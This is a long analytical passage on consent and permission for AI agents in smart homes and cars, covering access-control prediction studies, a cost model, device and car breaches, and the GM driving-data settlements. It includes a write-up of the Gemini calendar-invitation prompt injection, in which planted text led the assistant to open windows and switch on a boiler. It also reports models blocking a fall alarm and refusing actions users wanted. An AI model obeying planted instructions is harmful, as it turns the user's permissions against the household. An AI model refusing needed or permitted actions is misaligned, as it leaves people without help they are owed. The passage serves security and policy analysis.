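It also left out the answers that matter most for deciding when to ask. Participants could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only, with a request to be asked again. The researchers tested the system only on "always" and "never", which on average made up less than half of the answers, so the system never had to recognise when somebody wanted to be asked.

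Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tried a method that doesn't rely on a user's earlier decisions. They asked 307 phone users to describe their attitude to privacy in a few sentences and then decide whether apps could use features and data such as the camera, microphone or location. A model read each user's description and decided on the same requests.

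GPT-4o agreed with individual users 66.5% of the time without their descriptions of themselves and 70.4% of the time with them. False grants fell from 16.4% to 10.4% of all decisions, while false denials rose from 17.2% to 19.2%. With the descriptions, agreement ranged from 22% to 100% between users. Adding these few sentences made the predictions much better for some users and worse for others. Some of the users with worse predictions had described themselves as relaxed about privacy but then refused often, or as cautious but then refused little.

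Groschupp and colleagues also show that a designer can reduce wrong approvals by accepting more wrong refusals. They let the model allow a request only when its confidence was 100%, and refuse one when its confidence was at least 50%. It then decided 64.3% of requests by itself and never allowed anything the user had refused, but about 30% of its decisions were refusals of something the user had allowed. That could be reasonable for microphone access, but users would soon disconnect a home agent that refused so many actions they wanted.

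### The cost of a mistake with a lamp and with a lock

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, even though wrongly unlocking a front door can do more harm than wrongly switching on a lamp. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 requests to switch on a lamp and 1,000 to unlock the front door, with the error rates from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. For each device, the household wants 900 of the requests allowed. The model refuses 14.8% of those (133 requests) and allows 15.2% of the other 100 (15 requests). Its accuracy is 85.2% for both the lamp and the lock.

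The costs below are invented but not absurd. Wrongly operating the lamp and wrongly refusing to operate it each cost 5 cents in annoyance. Wrongly refusing to unlock the door costs $2, for the trouble of getting up and opening it. Wrongly unlocking it costs $500 on average, assuming one case in twenty leads to a $10,000 burglary.

| | Lamp | Door lock |
|---|---|---|
| 133 wrong refusals | $6.65 | $266 |
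| 15 wrong permissions | $0.75 | $7,500 |
| Total cost of mistakes | $7.40 | $7,766 |

The software is equally accurate with the lamp and the door lock, but its mistakes with the lock do about a thousand times as much harm. Most of the harm with the lamp comes from requests the software wrongly refused, and nearly all of the harm with the lock comes from 15 requests it wrongly allowed.

The same figures show when the agent should ask. Let *p* be the probability that the household wants the action:

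- Allowing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a wrong permission.
- Refusing it has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a wrong refusal.
- Asking costs the interruption, say 10 cents, if the person always answers correctly.

For the lamp, a question costs more than the worst mistake, so the agent should never ask and should do whatever the user is more likely to want. For the lock, allowing costs less than asking only if (1 − *p*) × $500 is less than 10 cents, which requires *p* above 99.98%. Refusing costs less than asking only if *p* is below 5%. Between those values, the agent should ask.

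But people do not always answer correctly. When Yan's participants had to approve each action, they let through about 40% of the overreach. If the household does the same, asking about the lock costs 10 cents plus (1 − *p*) × $200. Refusing is then cheapest when *p* is below about 99.1%, and asking is cheapest only between there and 99.97%. A fixed limit on unlocking protects a household better than a prompt does when people approve prompts carelessly.

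That conclusion depends on a wrong refusal costing $2. If it leaves a wheelchair user stuck outside and costs $50, asking beats refusing from about 80% upwards. The cost of asking also matters. If interrupting a driver in traffic carries a $5 risk, refusing is always better than asking, because it costs no more than $2. *From Intent to Action*, the benchmark for spoken commands in cars, sensibly treats leaving a matter to manual control as a separate outcome.

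For a fall alarm, by contrast, failing to act costs more than acting unnecessarily. If a missed fall costs $50,000 and a false alarm $50, the agent should raise the alarm even when the probability of a fall is only 0.1%. By that standard, the models in *PromptShield Home* were reckless to block the alert, even though blocking it seems cautious.

No benchmark here is nearly large enough to show that a model meets the lock's 99.97% threshold, which permits about one error in 3,000. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is that low, a model would have to handle roughly 9,000 relevant cases without a mistake, and *SMH-Bench* has only 1,100 tasks of all kinds.

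A model's own confidence is not a reliable guide to what users would decide. Groschupp and colleagues compared models' confidence in a decision with the share of users who had made the same decision. The two were moderately related for GPT-4o but unrelated for GPT-4.1, whose confidence averaged 97%. A product that lets a model unlock doors whenever it is "99.97% sure" may therefore be relying on a number that has little to do with what its users would choose.

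### Whether a good guess can replace a choice

The arithmetic makes permission a forecasting problem, and some people would object even if the forecasts were excellent. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, consent is something a person does intentionally. A friend who correctly guesses that you would lend them your car still has to ask before taking it. Predictions also rely on past decisions. A parent who has always let the agent turn down the heating at night may feel differently after bringing home a newborn, but the system would keep using the old decisions until somebody corrected it.

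One argument for letting software predict users' choices is that people often make those choices carelessly. Someone who clicks "allow" without reading seems to lose little if software predicts the answer instead. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command when a prompt asked them to approve it. The phone users in the study by Groschupp and colleagues did better, but they still allowed 45% of requests that an app had no good reason to make. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six requests of this kind.

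Users' reconsidered answers partly support this reply. Groschupp and colleagues showed users the model's decision and reasons in 611 cases where the two had disagreed. Users sided with the model in 48.6% of cases and against it in 42.1%, and were unsure about the rest. However, the model's explanation may have persuaded them, as the researchers acknowledge. Users did not see an equally fluent argument for their own first answer.

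When users had allowed an action and the model refused it, 59.8% changed their minds and accepted the refusal. When users had refused an action and the model allowed it, only 27.3% changed their minds, and 64.1% stood by their refusal. It seems that many people gave permission casually but meant most of their refusals.

This suggests treating a predicted "no" differently from a predicted "yes". A predicted "no" leaves things as they are, and the user can overrule it if the system reports what it refused, whereas a predicted "yes" leads the system to act on the house before the user has said anything. The reply that users approve requests inattentively does not justify acting on a guess. It shows only that their clicks were not real consent, which does not make the guess consent either. It would be better to improve the question or stop offering the action.

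Holding back because a model predicts the user would say "no" is dangerous in some cases, such as a fall alarm or a frozen pipe. Turning on the hall lights because it predicts a "yes" needs little justification, since the user can switch them off again. A user can also deliberately let a model guess about lights and heating within a set range. They have then consented to the guessing, provided they know roughly how often it goes wrong and what the worst mistake would be.

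Software trained to predict people's choices also learns their habits. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, participants who wrongly thought a tool needed some data agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system trained on those answers would share the data just as readily, and would score well on a test of how closely it matched them.

In both prediction studies, each participant also made decisions only about their own data or phone. A thermostat affects several people's comfort but usually has one account. An agent that had learned the parent's preferences perfectly would still have turned the heating down on Friday, because the parent likes an empty house to be cold and nothing in the parent's history would show that the daughter wanted it warm.

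## Demonstrated attacks and security failures in connected homes and cars

In the running example, the agent's mistakes came from serving the parent badly. Attackers can also misuse the parent's permission by planting instructions for the agent that holds it or obtaining the password behind it, or they can bypass it by breaking into the manufacturer's systems. The boiler or car then receives a command that looks properly authorised.

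### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority gets it to use its own authority on their behalf. A hotel receptionist with a master key can make the same mistake if a caller pretends to be the guest in room 12 and asks the receptionist to let a courier in. The caller never touches the key. The receptionist's error is following the caller's request, and a better lock would not prevent it because the receptionist is entitled to open the door.

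Prompt injection makes an AI agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. A conventional calendar program can only display an event's title, but a language model reads both the title and the user's request as text and may act on either.

### A calendar invitation that switched on a boiler

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used planted instructions to make Google's Gemini assistant control home devices, testing only on their own accounts. They put the instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, all of which outsiders can send. When the user later asked an ordinary question, such as what was on that week, Gemini read the planted text and followed it. It opened the windows of an apartment, switched on the boiler and operated the lights. According to Android Authority, a simple phrase from the user, such as "thanks",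 was enough to trigger the home devices.

The user had given Gemini two ordinary permissions, to read the calendar and to control the home, and Gemini stayed within them. Together, however, they let anyone who knew the user's email address operate the boiler. A person who approves one connection at a time is unlikely to notice the combined risk.

The study covers 14 scenarios, and the others are mostly digital, such as deleting appointments, copying emails and streaming video of the user through Zoom. Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of each by adapting a standard from car security. The impact grade is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. The likelihood grade averages six scores from 0 to 3. Four cover the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time an attacker needs, and the other two cover how often an opportunity arises and how much the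 victim has to do. They then rated the scenarios again, assuming the assistant had the defences they proposed.

| Scenario | Risk without the defences | Risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Critical | Medium |
| Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | High | Low |
| Operating the lights | High | Low |
| Finding the user's location | High | Low |
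| Deleting calendar events | Medium | Very low |

"Invitation Is All You Need" concludes that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, have that rating, so the published figure may rest on a slightly different count. "Very likely" on the paper's scale means that an attack is easy to carry out, whether or not anybody tries it, so the 73% is not a household's chance of being attacked.

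The lower ratings depend on some guesswork. With the defences in place, the researchers assume an attacker would need:

- **Equipment:** a cluster of specialised processors (score 1).
- **Expertise:** advanced knowledge of AI (score 1).
- **Knowledge of the target:** details of how the defences work (score 0).
- **Preparation:** several months (score 0).

The opportunity stays unlimited (3), and the victim still only has to ask a routine question (2). The six scores add up to 7, an average of 1.17, which is just inside the "unlikely" band that ends at 1.2. If an attacker could prepare in under a month, the preparation score would rise to 1 and the average to 1.33. The attack would then count as "moderately likely", and opening the windows would be a high risk again. AI coding tools could plausibly save an attacker that much time.

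The second set of ratings also does not measure the effect of Google's changes. The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Its full statement, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair reproduce on the project's website, describes three main changes: Gemini asks for explicit approval before risky operations, including device control; a filter removes suspicious links; and a classifier looks for malicious instructions in what Gemini reads. Google reran the original attacks and many variations internally and reported that the defences worked. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on the live product.

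The approval requirement makes the user responsible for catching whatever the classifier misses. A request to open a window should look strange to someone who has just asked about their appointments, so users may do better with these requests than Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. But the same prompt also appears when the user asks for fresh air, so they may get into the habit of approving it.

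Some of the researchers' proposals would interfere with the trip. One compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside material, and asks the user if the two differ. For the trip they always differ, because the 7:00 departure comes from the calendar. Another requires confirmation before an assistant acts on outside data. Under either proposal, the parent would have to approve the heating, the alarm and the car even though nobody had attacked the household. A program could instead pass the agent only an event's start and end times, which cannot contain a planted instruction. A false time could still start the car's heater at 3 a.m., but that is much less serious than an open window.

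All of this concerns Gemini in 2025. ChatGPT refused an imitation prompt injection in Michael and Roesner's mid-2026 tests, but those tests involved no home devices. Google changed its own assistant, so a household that connects an outside agent to Google Home also depends on that agent's defences. Google Home's block on unlocking doors might not stop an agent from opening a ground-floor window.

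### Break-ins that needed no agent

Strangers have also taken over cameras, vacuums and cars without deceiving any AI agent. These cases matter to households with an agent because the agent's commands pass through the same accounts and company servers.

In May 2023 the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the camera company Ring of letting any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos, among other failures. The FTC alleged that over several months one employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring's terms claimed a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development", but the FTC alleged that before January 2018 the company did nothing to adequately inform customers that people were reviewing their videos, or to get their consent.

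The second failure let hackers into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers, using passwords they had guessed or that had leaked from other services. Some hackers shouted racist abuse at children through the cameras' speakers, and one group of victims received a ransom demand. The cameras accepted the hackers' commands because the hackers had logged in as the owners. Ring had suffered several such attacks in 2017 and 2018 but did not introduce multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, until 2019.

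Ring settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement required it to pay $5.8 million, delete what it had developed from unlawfully reviewed videos, put safeguards on human review, and use multi-factor authentication for staff and customers. The FTC has since announced more than $5.6 million in refunds to customers.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, without their owners' passwords. He could have watched their cameras, switched on their microphones and compiled floor plans of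 strangers' homes. The AI assistant helped to find the flaw, but no AI agent was running any of those homes.

The owners had connected their vacuums to DJI's servers and had no setting that could keep Azdoufal out. According to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, the company found the fault itself in late January and repaired it with updates that required nothing from users. But DroneXL (2026) reports that a DJI spokesperson told The Verge the flaw was fixed, and shortly afterward Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums were still reachable, including the journalist's own. DJI had not yet applied the first patch to all its servers. The company also lists three security certifications that the Romo holds, so buyers cannot assume that such certifications rule out this kind of fault.

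James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, reports that someone who stole the certificate from one Shark vacuum, the file that identifies it to a server, could take full control of other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. The flaw exposed live camera feeds, maps of homes and Wi-Fi passwords. A researcher reported it in March 2026, but it was still unpatched on 20 July, when Mirchandani (2026), in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, put the number of affected devices in the millions.

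In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities, drove them around and yelled obscenities through their speakers, according to ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024). The AI Incident Database lists hacked vacuums in Minnesota, in Los Angeles, where one chased a dog, and in El Paso, where the owner had to unplug the vacuum. It also records that researchers had reported a security flaw in the model to Ecovacs before describing it publicly. The attackers steered the vacuums themselves, although the database describes the devices as "AI-powered".

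Cars have had similar faults in the systems that dealers and employees use. In *Hacking Kia*, Curry describes flaws that security researchers found in June 2024. With only a licence plate number, they could take over a Kia's online account in about 30 seconds. Depending on the model, they could then locate the car, unlock it, start it or view its cameras. The flaws affected most Kias made after 2013, including cars without an active subscription to the connected service, so declining to subscribe gave no protection. Owners received no notice of the access. Kia said in mid-August, about nine weeks after the researchers reported the flaws, that it had fixed them.

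*Hacking Subaru* reports that, five months after the Kia discovery, Curry and Shubham Shah found a way into Subaru's staff portal, which gave them access to customer accounts and connected cars across the United States, Canada and Japan. They unlocked a friend's car with her permission, and she received no message about it. Curry had first examined the owners' app and found it well secured, so an owner who had checked its settings carefully would have had no reason to worry.

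The portal also showed where Curry's mother had parked or started her car over a year, with about 1,600 coordinates accurate to within five metres. Curry had not known that Subaru collected this history, but the family seemed to have agreed to it when they bought the car and accepted enrolment in the connected service. Subaru fixed the vulnerability about 16 hours after receiving the report.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

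The calendar study, the Romo discovery and the two car hacks prove that the attacks worked on those products at the time, but not that anybody has used them to harm a household. In the Ring and Ecovacs cases, strangers did abuse devices in people's homes. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to know how many households were attacked in a given period and how many were at risk. None of these cases provides both numbers.

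The counts also measure different things. Hackers entered the accounts of 55,000 Ring customers, while the 7,000 Romo vacuums are devices that one person could have spied on. Kia and Subaru had far more cars exposed than either of these counts, but the researchers in those cases took over only cars they had permission to test. Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a poor guide to whose customers suffered most.

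Reports that no misuse occurred are only as reliable as the records behind them. DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, and Curry reports that nobody exploited the Kia or Subaru flaws maliciously. But Ring could not determine how many other employees had watched videos improperly, because it had not monitored their access. Car owners could hardly have reported an intrusion, because the system did not notify them.

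Researchers choose which products to examine and mostly publish the attacks that succeed, so a brand with no published flaws may be secure or may not have been tested. Published research also covers older technology more heavily, since companies have sold connected cameras for much longer than they have let AI agents control homes. Of the cases here, only the calendar study involved an AI agent, and it does not show how many outsiders would try to attack one. Burglars, for example, may find it easier to break a window than to get an agent to open it by sending an email.

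### Where better consent would have helped

| Failure | Could a better permission have helped? | What would address the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Planted calendar invitation | Partly, by separating calendar access from device control | Limits on what the agent can do after reading outside text |
| Ring employees watching videos | Partly, by asking clearly about human review | Restricted and monitored staff access |
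| Ring account takeovers | No | Multi-factor authentication and limits on password guessing |
| Romo vacuums | No | A server check that the token belongs to the device |
| Kia's dealer system | No | Stronger checks on who may use dealer functions |
| Subaru's staff portal | Only by reducing the stored location history | Secure staff logins and narrower access |

Better consent would have helped most with Ring's use of recordings. Many customers would probably have refused if the company had asked, in plain words, whether its staff could watch videos from their bedrooms. But the employee who viewed thousands of recordings might have ignored a refusal, so it would have protected customers only if Ring's software blocked staff from viewing those videos.

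Consent cannot prevent a break-in, but it can limit the damage. If Subaru had offered to delete location history after a week, and Curry's mother had accepted, the portal would have revealed at most a week of her movements instead of a year. Similarly, if a household keeps fewer of an agent's records of when the family is away, somebody who steals the account will learn less.

Kia owners without a subscription had not signed up for the remote functions but were still exposed, which makes this the hardest case for anyone who wants to rely on consent. Refusing the functions would protect owners only if the maker disabled those functions in the car until the owner turned them on. Until then, neither outsiders nor the maker's own staff and dealers could use them.

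The household's own safeguards work only on commands that pass through them. The checking program with three rules for the trip would stop a confused agent from unlocking the car, but a command sent from a manufacturer's staff portal would bypass it. The program also doesn't check whose wishes the agent is following, so a planted invitation could still make the agent heat the house to 21 degrees or warm the car at 6:30. Because the rules allow only limited commands like these, the attacker could waste some electricity this way but could not get in.

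Connecting an agent adds another account that attackers can break into. The hackers who took over Ring accounts gained access to cameras, but someone who takes over an agent's account may gain access to the calendar, the thermostat and the car at once. Multi-factor authentication makes these takeovers harder. Nassi and colleagues advise users to turn off every connection they do not need, but add that most people are not security experts and that companies should not rely on them to do this.

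They also recommend that assistants report each completed action and offer a button to reverse it, such as one that closes the windows. A notice that somebody had joined the account or unlocked the doors would have alerted the Kia and Subaru owners if the manufacturer had sent it to a phone number or address that the intruder could not change. Such a notice would offer less protection against a partner who already has legitimate access.

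## What the car-data cases show about consent given on paper

The researchers reached Subaru's location records through a security flaw. In the cases against General Motors (GM), regulators allege that the company itself collected and sold its customers' driving records, often after a dealer had clicked "agree" for the customer. GM has settled with the FTC, with California and with a coalition of 36 attorneys general, and is still fighting a private lawsuit. The GM cases show in unusual detail how a large company obtained consent for a connected device and what it did afterwards, though none involves an AI agent and all concern data rather than actions such as unlocking a door.

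### How drivers joined Smart Driver

OnStar is GM's connected-car service. It can call for help after a crash, give directions and start the car remotely, and GM has built its hardware into every car since the 2015 model year. Smart Driver was an OnStar feature that gave people feedback on their driving, presented as a kind of game. The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2026) summarises the drivers' allegations in the private lawsuit. They allege that Smart Driver recorded every instance of hard braking, hard acceleration, late-night driving, driving without a seat belt and driving above 80 miles per hour, and that the car then sent these records to GM over the mobile network.

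*GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data* (Walford, 2026) quotes state officials who say that one sign-up process covered both emergency help after a crash and a programme that scored drivers' braking. A buyer who wanted the emergency help therefore also joined the scoring programme. The drivers allege that from 2022 GM included three years of OnStar in the list price of every car, so buyers paid for the service even if they left it switched off.

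Many buyers never saw the sign-up screens. GM required dealers to activate OnStar when they sold a car, rewarded those who did and penalised those who did not. The drivers allege that dealers responded by clicking through the agreements themselves or rushing customers past them, and that GM knew. Michigan's attorney general also alleges that dealership employees often accepted the terms without the customer's knowledge.

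Customers who did reach the screens had trouble refusing. The drivers describe a small box that showed only the first paragraph of each legal document. People who tried to decline saw repeated warnings that they would lose all OnStar services. Customers who enrolled could leave OnStar only by calling GM. The GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it.

The states allege that GM's app showed more than 370,000 people as not enrolled in Smart Driver when they were, and that GM went on collecting and selling their data. An owner who checked the app and saw "not enrolled" would have had no reason to do anything more.

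### What GM sold

GM sold the data to the brokers Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which turned it into driver scores and reports for car insurers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) puts GM's income from these deals at about $20 million nationwide. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million. If both figures are right, GM earned about $2 per driver in total.

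Some drivers say they lost far more than that. Chad Weaver, one of the 47 plaintiffs in the private lawsuit, alleges that his insurer looked at his LexisNexis report in December 2023 and told him that same month that the premium on his Corvette would rise by about $50 a month. Weaver says he had no accidents, speeding tickets or insurance claims. Most of the other plaintiffs tell similar stories. Premiums rise for many reasons, though, and nobody has yet proved in court that the driving data caused any of these increases.

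Twenty-eight of the plaintiffs also allege that LexisNexis or Verisk attributed a family member's driving to them. The brokers replied that insurers assess risk by vehicle, regardless of who is driving. But the reports carried the plaintiffs' names and addresses, and could remain linked to them when they changed cars.

The drivers also allege that LexisNexis guaranteed GM a minimum annual payment if GM supplied data from a certain share of the cars it sold that year. Every customer who declined Smart Driver made that share harder to reach, which may help explain why GM put so much pressure on dealers.

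GM also collected precise locations. *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Oregon's complaint alleges GM recorded a car's position every three seconds from 2018, or 1,200 times in an hour's drive. From 2019 the records carried an identifier that linked them to a particular vehicle, and GM licensed them to Wejo, a British company that traded connected-car data.

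According to California, GM sold LexisNexis the locations where each driver switched off the engine. Over several years, a list of parking places can reveal visits to clinics, places of worship and other people's homes. LexisNexis did not use these locations in its driver scores. Verisk's contract prohibited GM from sending precise locations. When investigators asked GM why it had treated the two companies differently, GM said the contracts required it.

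Californian drivers avoided higher premiums because state law bars insurers from using this kind of data to set them, and insurers had not ordered reports on those drivers. GM still sold their data, and California argues that the sale therefore could not have been necessary for any lawful purpose, whatever the drivers had agreed to.

Oregon alleges that GM launched Smart Driver and began selling data to Verisk in 2015, while California dates the launch to 2016 and the sales to 2020. The settlements did not resolve these differences. The sales to the two brokers stopped after *The New York Times* reported on them in March 2024, and GM closed Smart Driver less than two months later, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026).

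### What drivers had been told

California's case depends on comparing what GM told customers with what it sold. During the OnStar sign-up, GM said that it shared data to develop its services or improve customers' "safety, security, and quality". It also said it might share data with another company if the customer had chosen that company's service or authorised that company to request the data. GM described Smart Driver as a way for drivers to learn about their own driving. In its California privacy notice, GM said it did not sell information about behaviour or location.

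GM could cite one part of these terms in its defence. Its privacy policy listed providers of "usage-based insurance", in which the premium depends on how someone drives, among the companies a customer could authorise to receive data. A driver who read the policy would at least have known that data could reach an insurer, but would have expected this to happen only after asking for such insurance. California alleges that GM sold the data whether or not the driver had asked.

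GM's website also offered a way to opt out of data sales. California alleges that opting out did not stop the sales to Verisk or LexisNexis. Clearer wording would not have helped these customers, because they had found the right page, understood it and made a choice that GM's systems did not carry out.

The companies that bought the data could not check whether vehicle purchasers had consented. Nebraska, which sued GM separately, alleges that GM told these companies that vehicle purchasers had consented (Nebraska Attorney General). A false assurance from the first seller can make every later transfer of the data look legitimate.

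GM also had internal rules that should have prevented this. Its 2019 privacy policy required the company to tell people how it would use their data, to limit that use to the context in which it had collected the data, and to assess risks in writing. California's investigators asked for the risk assessment behind the original decision to sell data to the two brokers, and GM could not produce one.

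### Settlements and findings

| Proceeding | Stage | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Final order, January 2026 | None |
| California | Settlement, May 2026, announced as subject to court approval | $12.75 million |
| 36 attorneys general | Settlement, announced 29 October 2026 | $220 million |
| Private lawsuit in Georgia | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss, April 2026 | None so far |

No court has found that GM broke the law in these cases. The FTC and the states made allegations after investigating, and GM settled them. GM did not admit wrongdoing in the $220 million settlement and said the agreement concerns a product it ended in 2024. Companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the payments do not prove the allegations. Still, the payments total $232.75 million, more than eleven times what GM reportedly earned from selling the data.

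The settlements bind GM whether or not the allegations were true. The FTC order bans GM for five years from giving location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies such as LexisNexis and Verisk. For 20 years, GM must also obtain "affirmative express consent" before it collects, uses or shares data from connected cars, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services. Drivers can ask for a copy of their data, have it deleted, and switch off precise location tracking if the car's technology allows it.

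The FTC (2026) explained in letters to people who had commented on the draft order that GM needs a separate consent for each unrelated service or feature, so it cannot again use one click for both crash assistance and driving scores. GM must publish the names of third parties that receive the data. It must also delete data it collected without express consent and ask the companies that received such data to delete it too. GM may not share anything further with a company that does not confirm receiving this request.

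Two of the letters show what the order leaves out. Someone asked for compensation for drivers, and the FTC replied that a Supreme Court decision prevented it from obtaining any money in the case. The car dealers' association asked whether its members could be liable for failing to obtain proper consent, and the FTC answered that only GM and OnStar could be liable under the order. Much of the alleged misconduct, however, took place at dealerships.

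The states' settlement addresses the dealers through GM. In the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*, the state describes these main requirements:

- GM must obtain affirmative, express consent before it collects or discloses driving and location data.
- It must run a comprehensive privacy programme, with regular internal and external assessments.
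- It must train and oversee dealers to protect customers from being enrolled in data collection improperly.

Walford adds that independent auditors will check how dealerships handle enrolment when they hand over a car. This matters because GM already had a privacy programme on paper. An outside auditor can find that the opt-out page does nothing, or that one dealership enrols every customer, without relying on GM to report it.

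California's settlement requires GM to delete, within 180 days, the driving data it already holds. GM may keep data only for limited internal uses or if the customer expressly agrees (Los Angeles County District Attorney). The lawsuit was the first to enforce the state's "data minimisation" rule, which lets a company collect, keep and share only what it reasonably needs for a given purpose. Attorney General Rob Bonta said companies "can't just hold on to data and use it later for another purpose", according to Engadget's *GM agrees to pay $12.75 million to settle California lawsuit* (2026).

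Requiring express consent addresses the problem of customers being enrolled without their knowledge. It gives less protection to a customer who sees the screen and taps "agree" without reading, as people usually do. The FTC's five-year ban on GM sharing data with the reporting agencies protects that customer too, because it applies even if the customer agrees. When the ban ends, GM may share the data again if drivers expressly consent, and their protection will depend much more on how GM asks.

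### GM's defence in Georgia

Drivers across the United States sued GM, and a judicial panel combined their cases before Judge Thomas Thrash in Georgia (case 1:24-md-03115). GM, LexisNexis and Verisk asked him to dismiss the claims. On 22 April 2026 he dismissed some and let most continue. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and ask only whether they would amount to a legal claim. His ruling therefore means that drivers can sue if dealers clicked through the screens, but it doesn't establish that dealers did so.

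GM argued that it had authority to obtain the data. It pointed out that at least ten of the 47 plaintiffs had enrolled in OnStar themselves, and that independent dealers, not GM, had enrolled most of the others. It also argued that it had "unfettered access" to the cars' computers, partly because it had installed them.

The Georgia court rejected the argument about installation. Judge Thrash wrote that, by that reasoning, a company that installs software on a computer before selling it could read everything the buyer later keeps there. He also thought it plausible that GM knew dealers were not obtaining real consent, since GM had set up the rewards and penalties and had publicly "reminded" dealers to tell customers about their choices.

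The ten who enrolled themselves have a harder case. They allege that GM kept collecting data after their subscriptions ended, which would exceed what they had agreed to. GM replies that they never withdrew their consent. The judge left this question, and most others about consent, for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. So the court has not yet decided whether GM's terms permitted the sales, or whether consent counts if a company gets it by misleading people.

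Capriel (2025) reported in *Public Roads, Public Data, Cos. Say Of Drivers' Privacy Claims* that the defendants also argued that drivers cannot expect privacy for what they do on public roads. Anyone on the pavement can see a car brake hard. Judge Thrash accepted that the argument may defeat a claim under Illinois law, but wanted evidence about the data first. A passer-by sees one moment of one journey, which is very different from a record of every journey for years.

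Even drivers who never consented may lose some claims. Judge Thrash found that they had plausibly alleged unauthorised access under the main federal anti-hacking law, but he dismissed that claim because the law compensates only certain losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in, and not higher insurance premiums. The federal wiretapping claim survived for data such as speed and braking, but not for location, arguably the most revealing data GM collected, because the law has an exception for tracking devices.

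Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026) lists the other main claims that survived. They include claims against GM under the federal law on stored communications, and claims against LexisNexis and Verisk under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reporting agencies to take reasonable steps to keep their reports accurate.

### Allstate and Honda

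Drivers can end up in an insurance database without owning a connected car. In January 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity, which supplied tracking software to phone app makers. Texas alleges that Allstate paid developers to build the software into apps such as Life360, which families use to share their locations, and gathered driving data on more than 45 million Americans through it. Allstate has said that Arity obtains consumers' consent and complies with the law.

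People who install Life360 clearly agree to share their location, since the app would be useless otherwise. They give that consent themselves, whereas dealers allegedly clicked to accept for GM's customers. The dispute is over whether Life360 users also agreed to share their location with a company most of them had never heard of, for a purpose unrelated to finding their children. If Texas is right, the fault lies entirely in treating their willing consent as if it covered that second use.

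In March 2025 Honda agreed to pay $632,518 to settle a case brought by California's privacy regulator, which had been reviewing connected-car makers. The regulator alleged that Honda demanded more personal information than it needed from people who wanted to opt out of data sales, and that its website let visitors accept advertising cookies in one step but required two to refuse them. It also alleged that Honda shared data with advertising companies without the contracts the law requires.

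Californians may authorise another person or a business to send privacy requests for them. Honda also allegedly made customers confirm directly that they had given this permission, even for requests where the law does not allow such a check. An AI agent would be well suited to sending opt-out requests to fifteen companies, but the rules were written for human representatives and firms, and a carmaker might well refuse a request from software.

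Honda's case was much smaller than GM's and did not involve selling driving scores to insurers, but it shows that a company can weaken consent through minor obstacles without making false statements about where the data goes.

### What the EU Data Act adds

American regulators mostly dealt with carmakers after the data had been sold. The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives people who own, rent or lease a connected product rights over its data from the start. Before someone buys a car, the seller must tell them what data it can generate and how to access that data.

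The user can then make several choices:

- They can obtain the data that is readily available to the carmaker, free of charge and, where feasible, continuously and in real time.
- They can tell the carmaker to send it to another company, such as an independent garage or an insurer.
- They can decide by contract whether the carmaker may use data that is not personal, such as technical readings that cannot be linked to anyone.

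The company that receives the data may use it only for the purposes it has agreed with the user, and must delete the data once it no longer needs it for those purposes. It may not pass the data to anyone else unless the user has agreed by contract. It also may not use a manipulative screen to steer the user's choice, or build a profile of the user unless the requested service requires one. Personal data remains subject to the GDPR.

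Under these rules, an owner could send driving data to one insurer for a quote without letting that insurer pass the data to a shared industry database. In GM's alleged arrangement, the data went to the database first, and insurers looked people up in it.

The Act also bars companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" because of their size, including Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, from receiving data through this route. A European household could use this right to have its carmaker send data to a small company's agent, but not to Google's. Lawmakers wanted to stop the largest platforms from gathering still more data, but the rule may frustrate people who already use those companies' assistants.

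The Data Act is also limited to data access. It gives nobody a right to operate the car, so it does not determine whether an agent may unlock the doors. It also gives its rights to the user, who is often only one of several drivers. If the parent asks for the car's location history, some of it may describe the daughter's journeys. The carmaker then needs a separate legal basis under the GDPR to hand over her personal data.

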